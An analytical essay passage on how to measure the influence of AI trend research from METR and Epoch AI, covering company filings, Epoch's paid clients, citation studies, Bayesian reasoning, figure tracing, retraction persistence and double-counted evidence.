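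Investors have a more direct reason to stay silent. A fund that concludes from Epoch AI's data that demand for chips will beat expectations makes money by buying before others reach the same conclusion. If it shared that conclusion before buying, it would push up the price it pays.

AI developers worry about rivals, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for cutting material from METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers of METR's report at least know that something is missing, because METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Readers of an ordinary prospectus aren't told whether anything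 was cut from the drafts.

### Why a citation proves little either

The law firm Cooley, in its guide for companies planning to sell shares, describes the prospectus as both a disclosure and a marketing document, with much of the marketing in the Business section. Companies therefore have a reason to cite whichever respectable source gives the largest number. A chip maker that cites a forecast of fast growth may have already expected fast growth for years, and would be unlikely to cite a forecast of decline.

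Anthropic, for example, cites IDC's forecast but disagrees with it, so its own higher estimate can't have come from IDC. The citation lets Anthropic present its estimate as higher than an outside firm's already very large one. Someone counting citations would still record this as one successful use of IDC's research.

Where a citation appears in a filing also matters. Anthropic's prospectus has over 90 pages of risk factors, where companies warn investors about what could go wrong, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't told. A reference to AI 2027 there would show that the company's lawyers thought the scenario worth a warning, but its managers might still dismiss it.

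Some citations would be better evidence of use. A power company might show how it used Epoch AI's forecast of electricity demand to calculate how many turbines to order. Or a company might cite an outside figure that hurts its case, which it would have little reason to do unless it took the figure seriously. Neither would prove that the research changed a decision, but marketing wouldn't explain these citations.

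### System cards and safety frameworks

AI developers also publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model, and safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Both are more likely than a prospectus to mention outside measurements of AI. They aren't on EDGAR, so a researcher has to download them from each developer. The researcher also has to count only one card per model release, excluding updated versions.

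A developer that mentions METR in a system card may only be reporting METR's tests of its model, which METR has run for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. The mention counts as uptake of trend research only if the developer uses METR's trend, for example to judge whether a model is improving faster than expected. Similarly, a developer that reports a score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath test may have no interest in Epoch AI's data on training compute.

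Developers can also estimate for themselves the trends that outsiders measure. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup in its research at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR's report estimated a speedup of roughly two times. A later card that cites METR's estimate might only be using it to confirm what Anthropic had already measured.

The best evidence that a developer uses outside trend research comes from Epoch AI's (2026) impact report for 2025 rather than from these documents. Google DeepMind paid for a paper with Epoch AI, known as "Rosetta Stone", on comparing models that have taken different benchmarks by combining their scores on a common scale. In the report, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, writes that his company uses the method to understand its unreleased models, and that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making".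 He adds that DeepMind is trying to extend the method to forecasts of dangerous abilities but may not use the result. Epoch AI chose which answers to print, so they aren't a fair sample of its readers, but Shah names the method and its purpose, and distinguishes DeepMind's current use from possible future use.

### What Epoch AI sells, and to whom

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work by client and year. As of late 2026 it has 17 entries for 13 clients, which fall into four groups.

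| Clients | Benchmarks and model tests | Research on trends and costs | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, Blitzy | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Investment firms: Sequoia Capital, Bridgewater Associates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government bodies: EU AI Office, UK science department, UK research agency ARIA | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Research organisations: Stanford's AI Index, EPRI, METR | 1 | 2 | 0 |

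AI companies paid Epoch AI almost entirely for testing. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model's mathematics, so these contracts are not evidence that AI companies rely on Epoch AI's forecasts. The only item in the table that was not testing is a joint report with Google DeepMind. DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*. *AI in 2030* extended trends in computing, power and data to the end of the decade and found that the obstacles to further growth could probably be overcome. That conclusion is welcome to a company that builds AI, and a buyer can find such a report useful without learning anything from it. The conclusion may still be right, and Epoch AI insists on editorial independence.

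Epoch AI's work for its other clients comes closest to selling forecasts. Sequoia bought research on how reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and reward, was scaling up. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, paid for a study of the power that AI training will need. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* also offers retainer clients an answer to any query within 24 hours, and lists the EU AI Office, Sequoia and Bridgewater as current or former clients.

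Epoch AI's list of paid engagements is incomplete. Epoch says it may leave out engagements under $30,000, and it shows only one joint report for DeepMind, while Epoch's annual report describes two DeepMind commissions. The annual report gives a total of 13 commissions and consultations in 2025.

### What a purchase shows

Epoch AI publishes most of its work free, so a client must want something the free pages don't provide. If the client is spending its own money sensibly,

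expected value with the commission − expected value of the free work alone ≥ price

and the price isn't trivial, because Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

Sales of commissioned research are a poor measure of whether free public reports had any effect. Suppose two funds each pay $60,000 for a report on chip supply. One has used Epoch AI's free database every week for two years, and the other had never heard of Epoch AI until a board member mentioned it. Both expect the report to add at least $60,000 of value beyond the free work, so their payments are the same even though the free work has influenced only the first fund. Better free work can even reduce sales, because a reader who finds the answer on the website doesn't need to commission a report.

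A purchase also can't show that the report changed the buyer's mind, because the buyer pays before reading it. The buyer may want speed, a private answer to an awkward question, or an outside name on a conclusion it has already reached. A second purchase is more informative because the client has seen the earlier work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both bought again, though some of OpenAI's repeat business was an audit of FrontierMath's data, which is closer to maintaining something it had already bought.

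Clients can also influence researchers. Epoch AI says that it chooses partners it can learn from, and that working with EPRI made its own work on energy more accurate. If EPRI's and Epoch AI's forecasts now agree, that may be partly because Epoch AI learned from EPRI. An AI company paid for the Rosetta Stone commission, which led to Epoch AI's free Epoch Capabilities Index. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for a model that produces a public forecast about AI companies.

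Epoch AI says that most of its money comes from grants and donations. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and its donor list shows about $9.96 million in gifts from that year, including a single $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. If the two totals were calculated in the same way, the 13 commissions and consultations brought in less than $350,000 in total. This estimate is rough because the two sources may date grants differently.

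METR has no sales to count because it accepts no payment for its work, only access to models and free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic gave up staff time and some secrecy to open its internal data to METR for 11 weeks, so it presumably expected something in return. That could have been a better estimate of its own speed, or an independent report to cite when critics asked about safety shortly before it sold shares.

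## What a citation shows about the reader

When funders count citations, they assume that anyone who cites a study has read it and learned something from it. Researchers have tested this assumption for scientific papers by looking for copied errors, asking authors about their own reference lists, and tracking papers that journals later retracted. Nobody seems to have run the same checks on AI forecasts, but METR's chart has had enough readers and revisions for someone to try some of them.

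### Whether the writer read the source

Copied misprints are a sign that somebody didn't check the original. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that a writer who misprints a four-digit page number has about one chance in 10,000 of accidentally making the same mistake as somebody else. If dozens of reference lists contain the same wrong number, nearly all of those writers must have copied it.

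"Read Before You Cite!" examined a famous physics paper from 1973 that had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. So 151 writers had repeated somebody else's mistake. If the other 45 all read the paper, then 23% of the 196 writers (45/196) had read it.

That is too generous, because some of the 45 may have made a new mistake while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper's list. With probability *R* the author reads the original, and otherwise copies the reference along with any misprint in it. Either way there is a small chance of a fresh misprint. If *N* is the number of citations, *T* the number with misprints and *D* the number of different misprints, the model gives

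R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

which comes to 22% for this paper. The formula assumes that the proportion of misprints has settled down over time. Without that assumption the estimate falls to 17%, and they summarise the results as about 20%.

Their definition of a reader includes anyone who consulted the paper or a trusted database when writing the reference, so it is loose enough to count somebody who looked up the page number but never opened the paper. It also excludes somebody who studied the paper closely but copied the reference from a colleague. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that few people would do this, since a person with the paper in hand gains nothing by copying, but that argument is weaker now that software passes whole reference lists between authors. Their model also gives every author the same chance of reading, though careless people probably make more misprints and read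 less.

Other attempts have given very different answers. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss a study by Broadus, who found that 23% of the papers he checked had the same error as a well-known book. They think he undercounted, because he assumed that anyone who copied did so from the book, when many may have copied from a third source. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that quoted a passage already quoted by an earlier work, and judged that six of them had copied it, though seven papers are too few for a percentage to mean much.

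None of these estimates applies directly to policy documents, but the same technique can be used on them. If the same wrong publication date, misspelt author's name or dead link turns up in several ministries' footnotes, that is good evidence that they copied from each other, as Ines did when she took METR's web address from another ministry's paper.

### Whether it influenced the writer

People can also read and cite a paper that didn't affect their work. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 researchers in early 2018 who had published a paper in 2015, and asked each about two of that paper's references. They got answers from 9,380 people about 17,154 references in 15 fields.

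The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the citing paper. Answers ranged from very minor to very major, where "very major" meant that the reference had motivated the whole project. Teplitskiy and colleagues excluded self-citations and found that 53.6% of the remaining references had at most a minor influence, such as adding a few sentences to the discussion. Only 17.6% had a major or very major influence, for example on the choice of theory or method.

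About 15% of the people Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed finished the survey, and they were recalling decisions from about three years earlier. Respondents may also have exaggerated the influence of prestigious papers. To check, the researchers showed a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited the reference. Low counts made people rate a paper's quality lower but had no measurable effect on how much influence they reported. This suggests that prestige didn't distort the answers much, though it doesn't rule out errors of memory.

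They also found that citations of famous papers were more likely to reflect real influence. The estimated chance of major influence was 6.2% for a reference cited once, 15.6% for one cited 1,000 times and 20.6% for one cited 10,000 times. If this held in policy work, a citation of METR's chart would be better evidence of influence than a citation of an obscure dataset. But *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, a preliminary abstract that appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project, reported that authors knew the famous papers they cited less well than the obscure ones, and that both influenced them equally. The published result is the better one to use because it relies on more careful comparisons, including some between two references by the same author. Still, because the finding changed between the two versions, it is weak evidence about fields other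 than those studied.

Yu, Murat and colleagues (2023), in *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?*, had to judge influence on policy documents from the text. They took 885 mentions of scholarly papers, up to five from each of 187 policy sources tracked by the company Altmetric. They couldn't analyse 29% of the mentions because the document could no longer be found, wasn't a policy document, didn't mention the paper or was the paper itself.

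| What the policy document did with the paper | Share of usable mentions |
|---|---|
| Supported an argument, mostly by listing related work | 41.2% |
| Credited the source of a theory, figure, example or method | 21% |
| Gave background or further reading | 18.3% |
| Built on the paper's content | 7.5% |
| No clear role | 11.6% |

Only the fourth row is close to instrumental use, and Yu and colleagues also count papers there that a policy document merely analysed as part of a review. In 13.6% of usable mentions, the paper was listed in the references but had no identifiable place in the text.

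Yu and colleagues weighted the sources almost equally, so a small advisory body counts about as much as a large international organisation, and the shares may not hold for policy documents as a whole. Coders also can't see influence that the writer didn't mention. Teplitskiy and colleagues make this criticism of earlier studies that relied on outside labellers, and it suggests that 7.5% is probably too low. But the 41.2% fits the Council of Economic Advisers report, where most of the footnotes I coded earlier as supporting references could have cited another source.

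### How much one citation should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can turn this into a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a reader learned something from a report, before we know whether they cited it. Let *a* be the chance that a reader who learned something cites the report, and *b* the chance that a reader who learned nothing cites it. Then

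P(learned | cited) = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p))

Suppose 1,000 officials have come across METR's chart and 200 of them learned something from it. Of those 200, 60 (30%) cite it. Of the other 800, 200 (25%) cite it because they need a footnote for a sentence about AI progress. That makes 260 officials who cite the chart, of whom 60, or 23%, learned something from it. Seeing a citation therefore raises the chance that an official learned something from 20% to 23%.

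The answer depends on the ratio between *a* and *b*. These rates are invented, and all assume that 20% of readers learned something:

| Learners who cite | Others who cite | Chance that a citer learned something |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 60% |
| 30% | 15% | 33% |
| 30% | 25% | 23% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 16% |

In the last row, a reader who cites the chart is less likely to have learned from it than one who doesn't. This could happen if people who understand the chart use it in internal spreadsheets, while people who know it only by reputation cite it in speeches and reports.

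We learn just as little from a missing citation when the rates are close. In the example with 260 citers, 740 officials don't cite METR, and 140 of them, or 19%, learned something. That is more than twice the number of learners who cite it.

If Ines puts the same footnote in five briefings, an analyst should count it roughly once, as with repeated versions of a prospectus.

How a document uses a source can be much better evidence of learning than the citation itself. Suppose that 20% of the 60 learners who cite METR use its figures in a calculation, and only 4% of the 200 other citers do. That gives 12 learners and 8 others, so an official who calculates with METR's figures has a 60% chance of having learned something. But only 20 of the 260 citations in this example involve a calculation, so most are excluded.

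Nobody knows the values of *a* and *b* for AI trend research. Surveying only people who cited a paper isn't enough to estimate them, because the researcher also needs people who saw the paper and didn't cite it. Economists had a similar problem when they used patent citations to trace knowledge between inventors. In a survey published in 2000, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty asked inventors about patents that their own patents cited and, as a placebo, about similar patents that they did not cite. They concluded that citations indicate communication between inventors, but with a good deal of noise. A researcher studying METR's chart could ask officials who cited it, and officials who wrote on the same subject without citing it, what they know and where they learned it.

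### Whether the writer understood it

METR's chart is a good test of understanding because in January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of its makers, published a list for METR of the ways people misread it. He had seen people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

| What a careless writer might put | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Claude Opus 4.5 can work alone for almost five hours" | The hours are human working time. |
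| "The new model is 10% better than the last one" | The uncertainty on each model is a factor of two or more in each direction. |
| "AI can do five hours of office work" | METR measured mostly software and research tasks. |
| "We can hand over any task that takes under five hours" | The model fails half the time at five hours, and some jobs need success rates of 98% or more. |

Time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that METR's follow-up found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because of the models' poor vision. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks would fall to about three to seven minutes. He puts the "coffee-making time horizon" of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about two minutes.

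Even the human times depend on judgement. METR combined the times of several successful people with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow times. An ordinary average would have raised the task lengths by about 25%. METR also left out people who gave up, since they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting them would have made the tasks look longer. Kwa defends these choices as reasonable and says that consistency between models mattered most. A writer who quotes "4 hours 49 minutes" as a direct measurement has missed these choices.

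AI companies compete over their scores on the chart, according to the New York Times, although Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the best one, 10% above it or 20% above it. The companies may know this. A high score could still impress customers and investors, so competing over it doesn't prove that anybody misread the chart.

The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a short staff paper published in its FEDS Notes series in July 2026, does much better. Its data tables describe the measure as a task length "for humans", which avoids the most common mistake. The chart's title limits it to software engineering, and a line underneath states that the confidence intervals aren't shown. These details show that someone involved in the note had looked at what METR measured.

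Leaving out the intervals still makes the table easy to misuse. It lists time horizons of 5.87 hours for GPT-5.2, 5.83 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.7 for GPT-5.4. A reader who skips the small print could conclude that OpenAI's models got slightly worse for three months in a row. Differences this small mean nothing when the uncertainty on each figure is at least a factor of two. Kwa says comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate estimates, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but they are not nearly precise enough to rank these three.

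A reader can also disagree with METR without misunderstanding it. The AI Futures Project extends the time-horizon trend to months-long tasks. Kwa thinks this is speculative because METR's tasks are all self-contained, while people doing a months-long project usually have to work with others. The forecasters know what METR measured but disagree about what follows from it, so a coder who marked their forecast as a misreading would be judging their opinion rather than their understanding.

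One could turn Kwa's list into a measurement by sampling 100 documents that cite the chart and checking what each says about it. Suppose 60 say only that AI is advancing quickly, 25 describe the measure correctly and 15 describe it incorrectly. The error rate among the 40 that describe the measure is 38%, but the 60 vague ones could have been written by any mixture of people who understood the chart and people who never looked at it. A correct description may also be copied from METR's caption. So this method is better at identifying people who didn't understand the chart than people who did.

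### Where a number came from

A number, error or wording found in only one source shows where a later text got it, as the copied page numbers in Simkin and Roychowdhury's study do. METR's figures are useful for tracing sources because METR has changed them more than once. It first published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026 it released a new version of the measure, which gave 320 minutes. In March it corrected a modelling choice, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anyone who quotes an exact figure therefore shows, usually without meaning to, which version they used.

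The Federal Reserve table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4.88 hours, so the figure didn't come from METR's January table. But 4.88 is close to the original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes (4.82 hours), and both round to "almost five hours". The table's figures for other models show which source it used.

| Model | First published | METR's January 2026 table | Federal Reserve, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
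| GPT-5 | 2.28 hours | 3.57 hours | 3.38 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.82 hours | 5.33 hours | 4.88 hours |

The table almost certainly uses METR's corrected data. Its value for GPT-5 is far from the original, and its values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 5% and 8% below January's, as we would expect after a correction of up to 20%. Its figure of 11.98 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 also matches METR's corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes.

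Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearer three and a half hours or six and a half, so we learn nothing about Claude from the second decimal place of the 4.88-hour estimate. That digit is useful only for tracing where a document got the figure, because nobody would arrive at 4.88 independently. Tracing is harder for older models. METR's January table put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, and the Federal Reserve table has 1.01 hours, so a document that gives only "about an hour" could be based on either version.

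Most models in the table have readable names, but GPT-5 appears as "gpt_5_2025_08_07_inspect". Inspect is a tool for running AI tests, and the label looks like a computer identifier, which suggests that the table was made from a data file and not from a picture of the chart. The latest model in the table came out on 5 March 2026, though the note's figures on AI adoption run to mid-June. The table may use METR data that was downloaded in the spring and not refreshed, or the cutoff may have been deliberate.

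All this establishes which data the authors took and roughly when. They credit METR, but they may have got the file from someone who had republished it, as Epoch AI does. Nor does the citation show what they concluded. The note's subtitle describes it as a guide to public data for assessing AI's impact, and someone compiling such a guide might include METR's chart while doubting that much can be learned from it about the economy. The table would look the same if the chart had made them more worried about AI.

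Copying from the note could be traced in the same way. Its table describes the measure as the task length where AI has a "50% change of suceeding", with two spelling mistakes. If a think tank's report repeats those mistakes next year, the think tank got its METR figures from the Federal Reserve, whatever source it cites.

Tracing is less reliable when writers use chatbots. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimated that a large collection of scientific papers used to train AI models contains about 12,229 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these, the retraction wasn't mentioned anywhere in the collection. An AI model could similarly have learned one of METR's old figures without the correction, so an outdated number in a report might mean only that its writer asked a chatbot.

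### When people keep quoting the old number

Citations of retracted papers show how often writers fail to notice that a source has changed. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and searched a large set of freely available articles for sentences that cited them. They counted a citation as coming after retraction only from the following calendar year, to allow for articles already in the queue at a journal. Of the 13,252 sentences that cited a paper after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before retraction.

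Most of these authors probably hadn't looked at the paper recently, since a journal's website normally displays the retraction. Some may have read it carefully years earlier and kept a copy, which would make them readers in the ordinary sense, but they didn't know it had been retracted. The problem extends beyond a few notorious papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that 53% of a random sample of 400 retracted papers from all fields had at least one citation a year or more after the retraction. However, 637 of the 2,210 citations went to a single paper. The study also tried to check whether the citing authors relied on the retracted results, but that part failed its own quality test.

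Citing works acknowledge a retraction much more often when it is well publicized. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination with autism, after a partial retraction in 2004. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38.2% of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 documented the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 71.7% documented either the partial or the full retraction. For two retracted papers about Covid-19, 47.5% of 200 citations acknowledged the retraction, also more than usual, according to a study listed by Hsiao and Schneider. Highly cited papers also tend to lose more of their citations after retraction, according to the summary of earlier work in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

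METR's March 2026 correction was much less dramatic than a retraction, changing recent figures by at most a fifth and leaving the general trend in place, so few newspapers would have had a reason to mention it. Judging by what happens after retractions, many documents will probably keep quoting the January values for years. An old figure in a 2027 document would be fairly good evidence that its writer hadn't gone back to METR's site, but only weak evidence that they had misunderstood the chart.

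METR's research on programmers is a more serious case, because the revision changed the message. In July 2025 METR published an experiment in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Many people remember the first number as "AI makes programmers 19% slower".

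In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up. It thought AI tools were by then probably speeding developers up, but it didn't trust its new estimate, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The people who would benefit most from the tools were therefore the most likely to be missing from the experiment.

No one seems to have published a count of who still quotes the 19%. Counting them would require searching for "METR" near "19%" in documents dated after the revision, with an allowance for slow publication like the one Hsiao and Schneider used. The coding would need more care than it does for retracted papers, because METR never withdrew the original result. A citation database wouldn't separate accurate uses of the result from outdated ones. A document that says early-2025 tools slowed down 16 experienced developers is still correct, but one that says in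 late 2026 that AI slows programmers down is out of date and applies the result to people and projects that METR didn't study.

An outdated quotation doesn't show why the writer used it. The writer may have missed the revision, or seen it and preferred the old number. The rest of the document sometimes helps show which. If a report quotes the 19% as current but also lists Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4.88 hours, somebody working on it had used METR data from after March 2026. That person could easily have found the February revision, so the old number is less likely to come from a footnote copied long ago.

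## When the reader already knew

A writer can copy METR's latest figure and describe it correctly without having learned anything from METR, because people who follow AI closely tend to hear the same news at about the same time. When a company releases a new model, METR tests it, investors hear about it from customers, and rival developers run their own tests. Suppose METR publishes a time horizon a month later, and a fund manager then tells clients that AI is improving faster than expected. The order of events doesn't show that METR convinced the fund manager, who may already have heard the same thing from customers.

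The release affected both METR's report and the fund manager's opinion, which is enough to make them agree. The report may also have influenced the fund manager, but we can't tell from their agreement alone. The release is a confounder, a common cause of what the forecaster publishes and what the reader believes. A big chip order would also be a confounder if it changed Epoch AI's estimate of computing power and an investor's forecast in the same week. Influence can also run from reader to forecaster, as Epoch AI found when it worked with EPRI.

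The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is a real case. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes an internal estimate from February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI used its own cybersecurity tasks and had timed human experts on over a third of them, but someone who saw both figures when AISI published its own in May might think it had slightly adjusted METR's. The figures are probably close because both organisations were testing much the same generation of models. METR proposed measuring progress by task length, which it calls the time horizon, so it may well have influenced how AISI measures progress without influencing the speed AISI found.

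### Measuring what a report adds

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has a quantity for what a report adds to what a reader already knows. It is called conditional mutual information, and it starts from a measure of uncertainty. If a reader thinks that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability *p*, then

uncertainty = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. A reader who thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who is 80% sure has 0.72 bits, and someone who is 95% sure has 0.29. The information that a report adds is

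I(Y; R | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, R)

where *Y* is the answer, *R* the report and *K* what the reader already knows. *H*(*Y* | *K*) is the reader's average uncertainty before reading, and *H*(*Y* | *K*, *R*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The averages cover everything the report might have concluded, so the formula gives how much a reader with that knowledge should expect to learn.

Suppose the question is whether the time horizon of the best AI models will double in the next six months, and that yes and no start out equally likely. An organisation collects public data, such as release dates and published test scores, and publishes a report concluding that the time horizon will double. Its conclusions of this kind are right 80% of the time. Three people cite the report.

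Ines, the energy official, has read nothing else on the subject, and the report moves her from 50% to 80%. Karl, an analyst at an investment fund, had already worked through the same public data and reached 80% by himself, so the report should leave him there.

Dana works for an AI developer and has never looked at the public data. She has test results from unreleased models, and these results give the right answer 95% of the time. They also point to "yes", so the report raises her confidence in "yes" from 95% to 98.7%. If they had pointed to "no", the report would have cut her confidence in "no" from 95% to 83%. Averaged over both possibilities, the report gives her 0.06 bits, assuming that errors in her data are independent of errors in the public data.

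| Reader | Existing knowledge | Belief in "yes" before | After | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | None | 50% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Karl | The same public data | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Dana | Internal test results | 95% | 98.7% | 0.06 bits |

All three might write the same sentence with the same footnote. A citation count would then show three successes, even though Ines did most of the learning.

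Dana knows much more than Karl, but she learns more from the report because her evidence overlaps less with the report's. If she had also studied the public data, she would have learned nothing from the report. A well-informed reader can still learn from a report if it uses evidence they haven't seen.

Karl could also forget that the report uses data he has already taken into account. If he treats it as independent evidence, he will go from 80% to 94%. Surveys before and after publication would record this as 14 points of learning, but his extra confidence has no basis.

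Nobody can list everything a real reader knows, so these numbers are unlikely to be measured outside an experiment. METR and Epoch AI also do original work that Karl couldn't reproduce from release dates, so he probably learns something from a new METR figure on the day it appears. Once newspapers have repeated the figure, another report adds nothing by quoting it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) shows what a reader like Dana does in practice. Under the heading "Evidence from the outside world", Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can do has been doubling about every four months, and cites METR's result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It then argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and turns to its own records. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer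 was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic could tell that Claude was improving without METR's result, but it may have learned from METR how Claude compares with rivals' models on the same tasks, which its own records can't show.

### Findings that people use without citing

Common knowledge can also hide influence, because writers stop citing what they think everybody knows. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea, method or finding becomes part of accepted knowledge and people lose sight of its source. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Merton (1980) tried to explain why this had not happened to his 1949 book, which people still cited. He suggested that obliteration might be rarer in the social sciences, but admitted that nobody knew whether it was. He thought a proper answer would need a detailed citation analysis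 and a readership study, which he called "hardly worth the effort".

Meng, Varol and Barabási have since measured this for physics in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023). They used software to find phrases that point to one discovery, and identified 343 topics with such phrases. They counted a "hidden citation" whenever a paper used the phrase but cited none of the papers that introduced the idea. On average there were 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. Meng and colleagues treat the figures for single papers as provisional because their method works on topics.

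They found that the more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely each mention was to cite the original. Around 60% of these hidden citations, where a paper mentions the topic without citing the original, did cite another paper that cited it, so following citations of citations would recover many of them.

Their method needs a phrase that refers to only one discovery, such as "METR time horizon". If officials learn from Epoch AI that training compute is growing quickly, a text search can't connect that idea to Epoch, because the idea has no such phrase. The researchers who made a discovery may also not use the phrase that readers use for it. For 78.8% of the original papers, the phrase appeared in neither the title nor the abstract. A search for uptake of METR's work should therefore include readers' names for it, such as "the METR graph".

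An organisation that nobody cites could claim that everybody has absorbed its work. Merton suggested that this kind of absorption, called obliteration by incorporation, was why people had overlooked his early contributions to the focus group, a method of interviewing people together. He seems to have been wrong. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, found that the citation pattern looked more like that of a "sleeping" source, neglected and later rediscovered.

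As readers absorb an idea, citations to its source should fall while use of the idea keeps growing, but the measured amount of absorption depends on the counting method. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* examined articles that use the term "evolutionarily stable strategy", from the biologist John Maynard Smith's work. The share with no reference to a source article by him was 62% in 2002 and 53% in 2008. When the study looked at the citations beside the phrase and left out articles that cited somebody else there, the percentages were lower and had no clear trend. Before claiming that a ministry has absorbed METR's work, an analyst should check whether it cites somebody else's account of that work.

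### One measurement counted several times

Epoch AI's impact report gives a total of 107 "notable mentions" of its work in media and reports in 2025 and lists four. One is *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the background research for AI 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) does use an Epoch report's model of how AI research proceeds. AI 2027 itself, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Epoch with the estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about 50-fold a year.

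Suppose a newspaper writes about AI 2027, and a think tank cites the newspaper. Counting the scenario, the article and the citation as three uses of Epoch AI's work would count one decision three times, and the few forecasters who made that decision already knew Epoch well. The newspaper and the think tank bring the scenario to new readers, but most of those readers probably never see that it draws on Epoch's work.

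AI 2027 depends even more on METR. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI system would be able to do any coding task that the best engineers can do, but much faster and cheaper. One of its methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from METR's figure of 15 minutes at 80% success and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, chosen after weighing estimates from METR's report that ranged from 2.5 to 7.5 months. The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR also reports scores, and uses time horizons for one step. In April 2025 the two methods gave Lifland median dates of 2027 and 2028. These estimates are not independent, because an error in METR's trend would have affected both.

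The same problem can mislead someone trying to judge the evidence. Suppose Ines starts at 50% and finds five reports of fast progress, each right 80% of the time. If they are independent, she should be 99.9% sure that progress is fast. If they all rely on a single METR measurement, she should be only 80% sure. To find out, she has to trace each report back to its data and count the separate measurements.

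By that count, AISI's estimate from its own tasks is a new measurement, but its 4.2-month figure is not, because AISI calculated it from METR's results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes the figure to METR, so readers could easily think that METR had announced it and AISI had independently confirmed it.

Estimates based on new data can still rest on an old assumption. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus applied METR's method with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. If human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI, the Lyptus, AISI and METR estimates would all be less reliable. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across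 most kinds of work, can share assumptions too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces Epoch AI's GATE model and an earlier model by Tom Davidson to the same method, which estimates how much computation AGI would need and predicts when it will be available.

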